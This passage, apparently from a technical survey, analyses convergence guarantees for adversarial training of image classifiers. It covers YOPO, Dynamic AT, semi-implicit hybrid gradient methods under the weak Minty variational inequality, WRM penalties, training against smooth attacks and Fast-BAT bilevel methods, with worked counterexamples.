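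The error floor in the example is also too high to be informative. At $n=3$ it is 25 with the factor $L^2/\mu^2$, or 2.5 with the printed factor. But any two perturbations in a ball of diameter 1 are at most 1 apart, so even a random perturbation gives a squared error in the weight gradient of at most $L^2D^2=1$. With $n=1$, getting the theorem's floor below 1 would take at least 43 full passes per weight update.

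### The perturbation that the theorem uses

The theorem evaluates the weight gradient at the visited perturbation with the smallest true attack gradient. Finding that perturbation would require a full backward pass at each of the $mn$ steps, which YOPO avoids. The algorithm Seidman and colleagues present uses the last perturbation instead. Devolder's theorem uses the point with the best function value, and finding that point would still take a full forward pass per step.

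The perturbation ball causes a second problem. In the proof, the attacker's gradient approaches zero, but the gradient need not vanish at a maximum on the boundary of the ball. For example, the loss $2\delta-\frac12\delta^2$ with $|\delta|\le1$ is strongly concave with $\mu=L=1$. Its gradient is 1 at the worst perturbation, $\delta=1$, and larger at every other allowed perturbation, so no valid upper bound on the gradient can shrink to zero. In image classification, the maximum is usually on the boundary. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion restricted PGD to the corners of the ball, the robustness of the trained networks hardly changed.

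Both problems disappear if the proof tracks the distance to the worst perturbation $\delta^*$ instead of the gradient. For a smooth, strongly concave loss, an exact ascent step of size $1/L$ multiplies this distance by at most $1-\mu/L$. Projection onto the ball cannot increase it, because $\delta^*$ is in the ball. A gradient error of at most $C(n-1)$ adds at most $C(n-1)/L$ per step, and these additions form a geometric series. The last perturbation therefore satisfies

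$$\|\delta^{mn}-\delta^*\|\ \le\ \Big(1-\frac\mu L\Big)^{mn}D+\frac{C(n-1)}\mu .$$

The error floor for the weights is then $L^2$ times the square of the right-hand side. In the worked example it is 0.35, 0.30, 0.37, 0.52 and 0.76 for $n=1$ to 5. All are below the trivial limit of 1, and they again fall and then rise, but the best choice is now $n=2$. This version needs no search for the best perturbation and allows maxima on the boundary.

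### The algorithm that people run

The original YOPO adds up the weight gradients from all $m$ rounds, including early rounds when the attack is still weak. Seidman and colleagues analyse an update at a single perturbation. Their approach can also cover the average of the gradients if the floor uses the average of $E(1,n),\dots,E(m,n)$. For $n=3$ in the example, this raises $E$ from 0.25 to about 0.45. When Zhang and colleagues combined YOPO with TRADES, which has a different training objective, they used only the final perturbation and found that adding up the gradients did not help.

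With a linear first layer, as in the original code, the $n$ inner steps in a round are equivalent to a single gradient step of size $n\alpha$, so they achieve nothing that a larger step size would not. Any guarantee for $m$-step projected gradient ascent with step size $n\alpha$ therefore applies to the attack. For a general smooth, strongly concave loss, $n\alpha$ must be below $2/L$ to ensure convergence.

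The proof also excludes ReLU networks. Zhu and colleagues make the same objection to the original analysis, which requires twice-differentiable functions although the experiments used ReLU networks. Smooth units would remove this objection, but strong concavity is as implausible here as it is for Dynamic AT. The shorter proof above also needs strong concavity so that each attack step reduces the distance and the robust loss stays smooth.

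## Can the rate be improved without assuming concavity?

The rate can be improved without assuming concavity, but so far only with full gradients and under an assumption that very simple networks violate. Kim and Seo proved that their semi-implicit hybrid gradient methods (SI-HGs) approach a joint stationary point at a rate of $O(1/K)$, compared with $O(1/\sqrt K)$ for Dynamic AT and YOPO. Instead of strong concavity, they assume the weak Minty variational inequality (weak MVI). Most of the gain comes from removing the noise of random batches. Later theorems that allow this noise, with batches of fixed size, give only $O(1/\sqrt K)$.

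### Kim and Seo's comparison

Kim and Seo list the rates of five training methods in a table. The rates are for the squared joint measure and omit additive constants, so the table does not show any of the error floors.

| Method | Gradients for the weights | Gradients for the perturbations | Assumptions | Convergence listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | Batches | Batches | None | None |
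| PGD | Full | Full | Loss continuously differentiable in the weights | "Global Convergence" |
| Dynamic AT | Batches | Batches | Smooth, strongly concave in the ball, bounded variance | $O(1/K^{1/2})$ |
| YOPO | Batches | Batches | Same as Dynamic AT | $O(1/K^{1/2})$ |
| Stochastic SI-HG | Full | One random image | Smooth, weak MVI | $O(1/K)$ |

The first four rows need corrections. FGSM training has a theorem for very small perturbation balls, PGD training has no proof of global convergence, and the theorems for Dynamic AT and YOPO bound the gradient of the robust loss instead of the joint measure.

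### How the method works

The deterministic SI-HG updates all perturbations at every step. With $f$ for the average loss and step sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$, it reads

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\alpha\big(2\nabla_wf(w_k,\delta_k)-\nabla_wf(w_{k-1},\delta_{k-1})\big),$$

$$\delta_{k+1}=\Pi\big(\delta_k+\beta\,\nabla_\delta f(w_{k+1},\delta_{k+1})\big).$$

The weight update extrapolates: it adds the latest change in the gradient to the gradient itself. The perturbation update is implicit, because the new perturbation appears on both sides. Solving it amounts to maximising

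$$f(w_{k+1},\delta)-\frac1{2\beta}\|\delta-\delta_k\|^2$$

over the ball. If $\beta$ is below $1/L$, the quadratic penalty outweighs any upward curvature of the loss, so this problem is strongly concave even when the attacker's original problem is not. At $\beta=1/(6L)$, each gradient ascent step of size $1/(6L)$ brings the perturbation at least six times closer to the solution. The method can therefore do without concavity because it never looks for the worst perturbation. It only improves the current one slightly.

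The function $w\delta$ illustrates the effect of extrapolation. The implicit step reduces to an ordinary gradient step here, so without extrapolation the method would be alternating GDA, which cycles around an ellipse and never converges. With both step sizes at ½ and a start at $(1,1)$, SI-HG moves through $(0.5,1.25)$, $(-0.25,1.13)$, $(-0.75,0.75)$, $(-0.94,0.28)$ and $(-0.84,-0.14)$. It spirals towards the solution at the origin, and its squared distance from that point falls by 25% per step on average.

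The stochastic version updates the perturbation of one random image per step but still uses the full gradient for the weights, so each step requires a full pass through the data. Its extrapolation multiplies the effect of that image's change by $n$ to compensate for the images whose perturbations stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, updating each perturbation an average of once takes 50,000 passes.

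Both versions must store a perturbation for every training image, whereas PGD training, Dynamic AT and YOPO start each attack from scratch. For CIFAR-10, this takes about 614 megabytes at four bytes per colour value. Kim and Seo attribute their better rates to the stored perturbations, because they make the extrapolation possible.

### The weak Minty variational inequality

Write $z=(w,\delta)$ for the weights and perturbations together, and let

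$$v=\begin{pmatrix}\nabla_wf(w,\delta)\\ \gamma-\nabla_\delta f(w,\delta)\end{pmatrix},\qquad \gamma\in N(\delta).$$

This is the vector whose smallest length is the joint measure. A step along $-v$ lowers the loss through the weights and raises it through the perturbation. The weak MVI says that there is some point $z^*$ such that, for every $z$ and every allowed $v$,

$$\langle v,\ z-z^*\rangle\ \ge\ -\frac\rho2\|v\|^2 .$$

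With $\rho=0$ this is the ordinary MVI, and the update never points away from $z^*$. A positive $\rho$ lets it point away, but the size of $v$ limits how much. Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020) introduced the weak version in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*. The strong MVI replaces the right-hand side with $\frac\mu2\|z-z^*\|^2$, which allows only one joint stationary point.

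Strong concavity restricts only the attacker's problem and allows any smooth dependence on the weights. The weak MVI allows the loss to curve upward in the perturbation, but it ties the weights and perturbations to a single solution. Hsieh and colleagues' function $w\delta+0.01(\frac12\delta^2-\frac14\delta^4)$, on which GDA and extragradient with shrinking steps settle into a cycle, is not concave in $\delta$. Without constraints, and with $z^*$ at the origin,

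$$\langle v,z\rangle=-0.01(\delta^2-\delta^4)\ \ge\ -0.01\,\delta^2\ \ge\ -0.01\,\|v\|^2 ,$$

so the weak MVI holds with $\rho=0.02$.

By Theorem 1 of Kim and Seo, if the loss is smooth and the weak MVI holds with a small enough $\rho$, the average squared joint measure over $K$ steps is $O(1/K)$, with no error floor. In the stochastic version, the measure is taken at the perturbations that a full update of every image would have produced, but the algorithm never computes those perturbations.

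Theorem 2 gives a linear rate under the strong MVI, so the squared distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor per step. For the deterministic version with $L=1$, $\mu=0.1$ and both step sizes at ⅓, the factor is $1/(1+\mu/3)\approx0.968$. Reducing the squared distance tenfold takes about 70 steps.

### Where the improvement comes from

The $O(1/\sqrt K)$ term for Wang and colleagues' Dynamic AT comes from random batches. If the method used full gradients and steps of size $1/L$, where $L$ is the smoothness constant of the robust loss, this term would become $2L\Delta/K$. An error floor would remain, but the rate would be $O(1/K)$, as in the SI-HG bound. The same is true of YOPO under the assumptions of Seidman and colleagues.

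Counting steps overstates the advantage of the faster rate, because each full-gradient step computes a gradient for all $n$ images. Ignoring constants, a full-gradient method needs $n/\tau^2$ single-image gradients to bring the norm down to $\tau$, and a method with batches of one image needs $1/\tau^4$. For $n=50{,}000$ and $\tau=0.1$, these are 5 million and 10,000 gradients. The full-gradient method needs fewer only when $\tau$ is below $1/\sqrt n\approx0.0045$.

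The absence of an error floor is a more substantial advantage, but it depends on solving the implicit step exactly. An approximate solution would add an error, though one that is easier to control than the error in Dynamic AT, because the implicit problem is well-conditioned whatever the shape of the loss.

The bounds also differ in what they measure. In Hsieh and colleagues' example, the joint stationary point is the origin, where the weight is the best one but the perturbation is at a local minimum of the loss, so the attacker could do better by moving in either direction. Without strong concavity, a small joint measure does not imply a small gradient of the robust loss. The SI-HG theorem therefore guarantees faster convergence, but in a less informative measure.

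### How much violation the theorem allows

The simplified conditions of Theorem 1 are $\alpha\le1/(6L)$, $\beta\le1/(6nL)$ and

$$\rho<\frac{1}{6\max\{\alpha^{-1}+4L^2\alpha,\ \beta^{-1}+12nL^2\beta\}} .$$

Both terms in the maximum shrink as the steps grow, so the largest steps allow the largest $\rho$. The first term is then $6L+\frac23L$ and the second is $6nL+2L$. The second is larger, which gives

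$$\rho<\frac1{(36n+12)L}.$$

For the deterministic version, $n=1$ and the limit is $1/(48L)$. In Hsieh and colleagues' example, $L=1$, so the limit is about 0.0208, which the example narrowly meets if $|\delta|$ stays below about 5. For 50,000 images, the limit is about $5.6\times10^{-7}/L$, so the weak MVI is barely weaker than the ordinary MVI.

The proof also works under weaker conditions than these simplified ones. The general condition in the appendix of Kim and Seo depends on $n$ only through $nL_{12}^2$, where $L_{12}$ measures the interaction between the weights and all the perturbations together. Each image contributes $1/n$ of the average loss, so $L_{12}$ falls like $1/\sqrt n$ and $nL_{12}^2$ stays constant. If $L$ is the smoothness constant for a single image, step sizes of about $0.15/L$ allow $\rho$ up to about $1/(40L)$ for any number of images.

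### The minibatch version

No theorem covers the algorithm that Kim and Seo ran on image networks, a minibatch version called MSI-HG. It differs from the analysed methods in three ways:

- It extrapolates from the previous batch's gradient to the current one, although the two batches contain different images. If the batches are independent, a single step has five times the variance of a batch gradient, but much of the extra noise cancels over consecutive steps.
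- It replaces the quadratic penalty with a box around the old perturbation and searches it with up to ten PGD sign steps from a random start. On CIFAR-10 the box reaches 14/255 in each direction, while the whole ball is only 16/255 wide, so the old perturbation hardly restricts the new one.
- It adds momentum to the weight updates.

Kim and Seo acknowledge that using full gradients makes each step of the analysed method require more computation, and that the minibatch version needs its own theory. They "cautiously conjecture" from their experiments that the minibatch version's rate is also better than $O(1/\sqrt K)$.

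### Extragradient methods under the weak MVI

Most other work on the weak MVI uses variants of the extragradient method. The variant of Diakonikolas and colleagues, EG+, takes a long trial step and then a shorter actual step. Write $F(z)$ for the vector $v$ in a problem without constraints, where it is unique. With step sizes $s$ and $t$, the method is

$$\bar z=z-sF(z),\qquad z^+=z-tF(\bar z).$$

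A short calculation shows why the trial step helps. If $s\le1/L$, the values $F(z)$ and $F(\bar z)$ differ by at most $\|F(z)\|$, which implies $\langle F(\bar z),F(z)\rangle\ge\frac12\|F(\bar z)\|^2$. Since $z=\bar z+sF(z)$, the weak MVI at $\bar z$ gives

$$\langle F(\bar z),\,z-z^*\rangle\ \ge\ \frac{s-\rho}2\,\|F(\bar z)\|^2 .$$

Expanding the squared distance after the actual step then yields

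$$\|z^+-z^*\|^2\ \le\ \|z-z^*\|^2-t\,(s-\rho-t)\,\|F(\bar z)\|^2 .$$

The iterates approach $z^*$ as long as $t<s-\rho$. Summing the inequalities over $K$ steps gives an $O(1/K)$ rate. The trial step must be longer than $\rho$, so a method whose trial steps shrink to zero eventually loses this guarantee. This is consistent with Hsieh and colleagues' example, on which extragradient with shrinking steps fails.

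Diakonikolas and colleagues used $s=1/L$ and $t=1/(2L)$ and proved convergence on unconstrained problems for $\rho<1/(4L)$. Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*, raised the limit to $1/L$ and extended the result to constrained problems, which adversarial training requires because perturbations must stay within a ball. They also proved that EG+ with $s=1/L$ and a fixed $t$ fails on some problem whenever $\rho\ge s-t$, so the calculation above cannot be improved.

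One version of their method lengthens the trial step wherever the local curvature allows. It reaches the solution in Hsieh and colleagues' example with an unstable cycle, whereas EG+ converges to an outer, attracting cycle.

Other methods need less computation per step. *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* (2022) keeps the $O(1/K)$ rate with one new gradient per step instead of two, and *Accelerated Single-Call Methods for Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2022) does the same with constraints. SI-HG is most similar to a multi-step GDA method from *Semi-Anchored Multi-Step Gradient Descent Ascent Method* (2021). That method converges under the weak MVI, where plain multi-step GDA has no such guarantee. Kim and Seo do not include it in their comparison of multi-step GDA methods.

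Faster rates require stronger assumptions or more information. *Fast Extra Gradient Methods for Smooth Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2021) reaches $O(1/K^2)$ for the squared norm under negative comonotonicity. This condition requires an inequality similar to the weak MVI to hold for every pair of points, not just between each point and one solution. *Accelerated Algorithms for Constrained Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization and Comonotone Inclusion* (2022) describes negative comonotonicity as a special case of the weak MVI. *Beyond first-order methods for non-convex non-concave min-max optimization* (2023) uses higher derivatives under a generalised weak MVI. Its second-derivative method needs on the order of $1/\tau$ steps instead of $1/\tau^2$, but second derivatives take a lot of computation for large networks.

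### What random batches cost

Random batches are a particular problem here because the trial step cannot shrink to average out the noise. The noise therefore moves the trial point by a fixed amount, which biases the gradient there unless $F$ is linear and there are no constraints.

*Solving stochastic weak Minty variational inequalities without increasing batch size* (Pethick, Fercoq and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of $(w-0.9)(\delta-0.9)$ with both variables in $[-1,1]$. Shrinking only the actual step brings the iterates near the solution at $(0.9,0.9)$, but no closer than a distance that depends on the trial step.

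The remedy is to carry part of each trial step's estimate over to the next. To correct for the change in position, the algorithm also computes the current batch's gradient at the previous point, so each step takes three gradients. The trial step keeps its full length while the actual step shrinks. The expected squared measure then falls like $1/\sqrt K$ with a fixed batch size. The method also allows constraints, and the limit on $\rho$ approaches $1/L$ as the actual steps become small.

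The theorem extends to a family of methods with alternating updates, including a nonlinear primal-dual hybrid gradient method. This makes it the closest result to a theorem for MSI-HG. However, Pethick and colleagues tested their methods only on small constructed problems. Applying them to adversarial training would require storing a perturbation for every image. To keep the gradient estimate unbiased with batches of 128 on CIFAR-10, the attacker's part of the gradient would have to be multiplied by about 390 for images in the batch and set to zero for all others.

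Larger batches preserve the $O(1/K)$ rate per step, but not per image. *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization* (2025) proves that rate for a stochastic extragradient method that computes one new gradient per step, if the batch size grows in proportion to $K$. A run of $K$ steps then uses a number of images $N$ on the order of $K^2$, so the squared norm falls like $1/\sqrt N$.

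The table gives all the limits on $\rho$ in the convention used above. Kim and Seo define $L$ differently, which changes its value by at most a factor of two.

| Method | Constraints | Batches for the weights | Limit on $\rho$ | Squared measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EG+ (Diakonikolas and colleagues) | No | Full gradients | $1/(4L)$ | $1/K$ |
| Constrained EG+ (Pethick and colleagues) | Yes | Full gradients | $1/L$ | $1/K$ |
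| Deterministic SI-HG (Kim and Seo) | Yes | Full gradients | $1/(48L)$ | $1/K$ |
| Stochastic SI-HG (Kim and Seo) | Yes | Full gradients | $1/((36n+12)L)$ | $1/K$ |
| Single-call extragradient (*Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization*) | No | Growing with $K$ | $1/L$ | $1/K$ |
| Bias-corrected extragradient (Pethick and colleagues) | Yes | Fixed size | $1/L$ | $1/\sqrt K$ |

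### Do neural networks satisfy the weak MVI?

The weak MVI rules out most problems with several separate solutions. Suppose $z_0$ is a joint stationary point inside the ball, different from $z^*$, and $v$ grows in proportion to the distance from $z_0$ in every direction. Near $z_0$, the left-hand side of the weak MVI is then proportional to that distance and negative in some directions, while $\|v\|^2$ is proportional to the square of the distance. The inequality therefore fails at some points close to $z_0$, whatever the value of $\rho$.

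A second training image is enough to make the weak MVI fail. With one image, Hsieh and colleagues' function satisfies the condition with $\rho=0.02$ because the weights respond to the attacker's perturbation. If the function is averaged over two images that share the weight $w$ but have their own perturbations, opposite perturbations cancel in the weight gradient at $w=0$, so the weights no longer respond to them. The averaged function has three joint stationary points, with perturbations $(0,0)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and violates the weak MVI for every $\rho$.

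Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 perturbs about 154 million colour values, and an 18-layer residual network has about 11 million weights. Most small changes to the perturbations can therefore cancel in the same way, at least to first order.

The weak MVI can fail even without an attacker. The loss $(1-w_1w_2)^2$ of a network with two weights in sequence is zero along the curve $w_1w_2=1$. Take $(1,1)$ as the solution. The weak MVI requires $\rho\ge11.5$ at $(2.02,0.5)$ and $\rho\ge117$ at $(2.002,0.5)$, and the required $\rho$ grows without limit closer to the curve. Subtracting $\frac12\delta^2$ makes this loss strongly concave in a perturbation $\delta$, but the weak MVI still fails, so strong concavity does not imply the weak MVI. Hsieh and colleagues' function shows that the reverse implication also fails.

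Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that their theorem needs the condition only within a ball around the solution, with a radius twice the distance from the starting point to the solution. This does not help here, because the same failure occurs on parts of the curve arbitrarily close to $(1,1)$. ReLU networks have similar curves of solutions, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Weight decay removes this freedom, but swapping two hidden units still gives a second solution.

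The examples shown to satisfy the weak MVI are much smaller than neural networks. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe a two-player game from reinforcement learning that satisfies the weak MVI but neither the ordinary MVI nor negative comonotonicity. Adversarial training is part of their motivation, but none of their examples is a neural network.

Kim and Seo defend the assumption with three arguments. First, it is weaker than several older conditions, though it may still not hold for networks. Second, algorithms designed under the MVI have worked well in deep learning, though they may work for other reasons. Third, Kim and Seo cite a 2020 paper by Mingrui Liu and colleagues for the observation that the MVI holds while stochastic gradient descent trains networks in ordinary minimisation.

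That observation is compatible with the counterexamples, because a condition can hold along a training run and fail nearby. On $(1-w_1w_2)^2$, gradient descent with small steps from $(2,1)$ ends near $(1.82,0.55)$, and every step has a component towards that endpoint. The convergence proofs use the condition only at points the algorithm visits, so it would be enough for the condition to hold there. But the endpoint is known only after the run, and the evidence comes from training without an attacker. Kim and Seo offer no measurement for adversarial training and call the connection with the MVI "a non-trivial research topic by itself".

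## Can a guarantee be had by changing the problem?

Changing the problem can give a guarantee if the loss is smooth. Two methods have convergence theorems that do not assume concavity, because they replace the search for the worst perturbation in the ball with an easier problem. Other methods keep more of the original problem, but their guarantees are weaker or missing. A stationary point of the easier problem may be far from stationary for the original one.

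### A penalty instead of a ball

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, remove the limit on the perturbation and subtract a penalty that grows with its size. With a quadratic penalty, their method, WRM, minimises the average over the training images of

$$\phi_\gamma(w)=\max_\delta\Big\{f(w,\delta)-\frac\gamma2\|\delta\|^2\Big\},$$

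where $f$ is the loss on one image. Suppose the attacker's gradient changes at most $L_{\delta\delta}$ times as much as the perturbation. The loss then curves upward by at most $L_{\delta\delta}$ in any direction, while the penalty curves downward by $\gamma$ in every direction. If $\gamma$ is larger than $L_{\delta\delta}$, the difference is strongly concave with constant $\gamma-L_{\delta\delta}$. Strong concavity is therefore a consequence of choosing a large penalty and not an assumption about the network. ReLU networks are excluded, because no quadratic penalty can outweigh an upward kink.

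The algorithm draws a training image, runs gradient ascent on the penalised loss from the unaltered image, and takes one weight step at the result. If every attack comes within $\xi$ of the penalised maximum, the theorem reads

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb E\,\|\nabla F(w_k)\|^2\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_F\Delta}{K}}+\frac{2L_{w\delta}^2\,\xi}{\gamma-L_{\delta\delta}},\qquad L_F=L_{ww}+\frac{L_{w\delta}L_{\delta w}}{\gamma-L_{\delta\delta}} .$$

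Here $F$ is the average of $\phi_\gamma$ over the data, and $\Delta$ is the most that $F$ can fall. The bound has the same form as the one for Dynamic AT, with $\gamma-L_{\delta\delta}$ in place of $\mu$. The floor is easier to lower here because gradient ascent on a smooth, strongly concave function reduces $\xi$ by a constant factor per step. Sinha and colleagues used 15 steps and reported that training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

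The penalty limits how far the attack can go. At the penalised maximum, $\gamma\delta^*$ equals the attacker's gradient, and smoothness then gives

$$\|\delta^*\|\ \le\ \frac{\|\nabla_\delta f(w,0)\|}{\gamma-L_{\delta\delta}} .$$

Longer perturbations require a smaller $\gamma$, but the theorem no longer applies once $\gamma$ drops to $L_{\delta\delta}$. Jin and colleagues' function $0.2\,w\delta-\cos\delta$ has $L_{\delta\delta}=1$. At $w=1$, the worst perturbation in $[-2\pi,2\pi]$ is 3.34, with a loss of 1.65. With $\gamma=1.1$, just above the limit, the penalised attack stops at 0.89, where the loss is −0.46. At $w=0$, the attack stays at 0 for any $\gamma\ge1$, although the worst perturbations are $\pi$ and $-\pi$.

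WRM gives no support for the concavity assumption behind Dynamic AT, because a hard limit adds no curvature inside the ball. Sinha and colleagues do prove a link between penalties and limits. If an adversary may alter the training images as long as the average of $\frac12\|\delta\|^2$ is at most $\rho$ (possibly splitting an image's weight between several altered versions), the worst average loss is

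$$\min_{\gamma\ge0}\ \Big\{\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_{\gamma,i}(w)\Big\}.$$

But someone who fixes $\rho$ first cannot choose $\gamma$ freely, and the minimising $\gamma$ may be below $L_{\delta\delta}$. The adversary's budget is also an average over all images, so it can change some images a lot and leave others unchanged.

The formula still gives a bound on the original robust loss, because the expression in braces is an upper bound for every $\gamma$. In the CIFAR-10 ball with $\epsilon=8/255$, no perturbation has a squared length above 3.02, so the loss on an image is at most $\phi_\gamma+1.51\gamma$. This bound rules out misclassification under every perturbation only if it is below $\ln2\approx0.69$. Even if $\phi_\gamma$ were zero, $\gamma$ would have to be below 0.46, and the theorem applies only if $L_{\delta\delta}$ is smaller than $\gamma$.

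Sinha and colleagues say that their theory covers small perturbations. In their main experiment on MNIST, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved the penalty to train against larger perturbations, strong concavity failed for more than 10%. They describe WRM as a heuristic in that regime, where it did worse than other methods, especially against pixel-wise attacks. A penalty on the largest pixel change would suit the pixel-wise ball better, but the theorem does not cover it. Such a penalty would depend only on the most altered pixel, so it would add no curvature in the directions of the other pixels.

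Solving the penalised problem exactly can also lead to the wrong weights. FGSM training fails on the function $w\delta-\frac13\delta^3$ with $|\delta|\le2$, for which $L_{\delta\delta}=4$ and the robust loss is lowest at $w=1$. With $\gamma=5$ and the same limit on $\delta$, the penalised objective is lowest at $w=0$, where the attacker's best choice is $\delta=0$. WRM therefore converges to $w=0$, the same non-stationary point of the robust loss as FGSM training.

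### Training against the attack that is run

Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, give up on the worst perturbation and use whatever a particular attack finds. Let $A(w)$ be the attack's output at weights $w$. The new problem is to minimise

$$g(w)=f\big(w,A(w)\big),$$

or, with several attacks, the largest of these losses, averaged over random starting points. With one attack, this is an ordinary minimisation problem with the gradient

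$$\nabla g(w)=\nabla_wf(w,A(w))+DA(w)^\top\nabla_\delta f(w,A(w)).$$

The matrix $DA(w)$ describes how the attack's output changes with the weights. Standard adversarial training leaves out the second term, which vanishes if the attack ends at an exact maximum inside the ball. Computing this term requires backpropagating through all the attack steps. Fiez and colleagues estimate that the gradient takes at most twice as much computation as evaluating $g$.

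Their theorem assumes that the loss is bounded, Lipschitz and smooth, with second derivatives that are also Lipschitz. The attack must be smooth too, so $A(w)$ and its derivative may change at most in proportion to the change in the weights. The objective is then weakly convex, and stochastic gradient descent reduces the gradient of its Moreau envelope to $\tau$ in $O(\tau^{-4})$ updates. If the attacks are deterministic, a proximal method needs about $\tau^{-3}$ gradient computations per attack, or about $\tau^{-2}$ times a polynomial in the number of attacks.

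There is no error floor, because a poor attack is part of the problem's definition and no longer counts as an error. But the constants can be very large. With $T$ gradient ascent steps of size $\eta$, the bound on how fast the output changes with the weights is $(1+\eta L)^T$, and the number of updates the theorem requires grows at least as the fourth power of this bound. For a ten-step attack with $\eta=0.1/L$, the theorem requires at least 167 times as many updates as for a fixed perturbation. With $\eta=0.5/L$, the factor is about 12 million.

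If the loss is concave in the perturbation, the bound on the output's rate of change falls to $\eta LT$, and if it is strongly concave, the bound is $\kappa$ for any number of steps. Fiez and colleagues also measured $\|\nabla g\|$ on MNIST for attacks of 20 to 100 steps and found it grew much more slowly than exponentially. The worst-case constants may therefore be far too pessimistic.

PGD is not a smooth attack, because its sign steps make $A(w)$ jump in the same way as FGSM's output. Projection causes a milder problem, which Fiez and colleagues demonstrate with $f(w,\delta)=w\delta$ and $\delta$ in $[0,1]$. For positive $w$, one ascent step from zero gives

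$$A(w)=\min(1,\eta w),\qquad g(w)=w\min(1,\eta w).$$

The slope of $g$ drops from 2 to 1 at $w=1/\eta$. A weakly convex function cannot have such a kink, so the theorem does not apply.

For their adversarial training experiment, Fiez and colleagues therefore used ten plain gradient steps, without taking the gradient's sign or projecting. These perturbations are not confined to a ball, and their size depends on the network's gradients. One way to confine them would be to set $\delta=\epsilon\tanh(u)$ for each pixel and run gradient ascent on $u$. The attack would then be smooth if the network is. But the perturbation could only approach the edges of the ball, where most strong perturbations lie, and the ascent would slow down as it got closer.

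If every output lies in the ball and comes within $a$ of the maximum loss, $g$ is within $a$ of the robust loss. With a weak attack, the two problems can have different solutions. Take $w\delta$ without constraints, with its solution at the origin, and let the attack start from random points with mean $m$. After $T$ steps the average objective is $mw+T\eta w^2$, which is smallest at

$$w=-\frac{m}{2T\eta}.$$

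More attack steps bring this closer to zero. Training without the second gradient term stops at $-m/(T\eta)$, twice as far from zero. Fiez and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a toy generative model with one parameter per player, where the attack's starting points averaged 0.25. With 100 ascent steps, training with the full gradient came closer to the correct parameter than training without the second term, but neither reached it until the number of steps was raised to 1,000.

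Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2021) limit the attacker in another way and call the resulting solution a greedy adversarial equilibrium. As Fiez and colleagues describe it, the attacker can move only along paths on which the loss keeps rising, and the weights must be a stationary point of a smoothed version of the highest loss the attacker can reach this way. In Jin and colleagues' example at $w=0.5$, an attacker on the lower peak, where the loss is 0.69, cannot move to the higher peak, where the loss is 1.32, because the loss falls in between.

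Such an equilibrium always exists for bounded functions with Lipschitz gradients and second derivatives, and Mangoubi and Vishnoi's algorithm finds one in polynomial time. But this guarantee is for general minimax problems without a perturbation ball, and it does not cover any of the standard training loops. The algorithm also uses second derivatives with respect to the perturbation.

### Separate objectives for attack and training

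A bilevel problem has an outer and an inner problem, each with its own objective. In adversarial training, this allows the attack to maximise something other than the training loss. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, use this freedom to make the inner problem easy. Their method, Fast-BAT, linearises the loss at a starting perturbation $z$ and subtracts a quadratic:

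$$\delta^*(w)=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big\{\langle\nabla_\delta f(w,z),\,\delta-z\rangle-\frac\lambda2\|\delta-z\|^2\Big\}=\Pi\Big(z+\frac1\lambda\nabla_\delta f(w,z)\Big).$$

The solution is a single projected gradient step of size $1/\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues show that replacing the gradient with its sign gives Fast AT, the random-start version of FGSM training. The derivative of the sign is zero almost everywhere, so Fast AT has no term for how the attack changes with the weights. Zhang and colleagues consider strong guarantees for such an algorithm "unlikely (if not impossible)".

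Without the sign, the response matters, and the weight gradient becomes

$$\nabla_wf(w,\delta^*)+\frac1\lambda\,\nabla^2_{w\delta}f\;H\,\nabla_\delta f(w,\delta^*).$$

The matrix $H$ drops the pixels at the edge of the ball and keeps those strictly inside it. Zhang and colleagues state that Fast-BAT converges at a rate of $O(1/\sqrt K)$ to a stationary point or a small neighbourhood of one, "under some assumptions on the gradient bias".

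These assumptions have a lot to cover, because the update differs from the true gradient in several ways:

- The algorithm evaluates the mixed derivative at $\delta^*$, but differentiating the formula for $\delta^*$ gives the derivative at $z$.
- In the version that performed best, $z$ comes from an earlier gradient step that also depends on the weights. The formula treats it as a constant.
- The true gradient gives both terms equal weight. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the second term has a relative weight of $0.1\lambda$, which is about 0.5% for $\epsilon=8/255$.

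With so little weight on the second term, the tested algorithm is close to ordinary training on plain gradient-step perturbations. It still reached 45.19% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=8/255$, compared with 43.24% for GradAlign and 41.87% for Fast AT. An epoch took 61 seconds, compared with 75 for GradAlign and 23 for Fast AT.

Projection also leaves kinks in the objective. For the function $w\delta$ with $|\delta|\le1$ and $z=0$, Fast-BAT's objective is $w\min(1,w/\lambda)$ when $w$ is positive. This is the function with a downward kink that Fiez and colleagues use. Researchers studying bilevel problems with linear constraints, which include the pixel-wise ball, have tried to deal with these kinks.

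Khanduri and colleagues (2023) add a small random linear term to the inner objective. This moves the kink to a random position, so the algorithm almost surely never lands on it. *First-Order Methods for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2024) called Khanduri and colleagues' result the best so far for this class. But the random term does not remove the kink, and for nonconvex problems their rate assumes that the objective is weakly convex, which is not true of the example above. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) also uses random perturbations. Averaging the objective over a random shift with a smooth density would turn the kink into a gradual bend.

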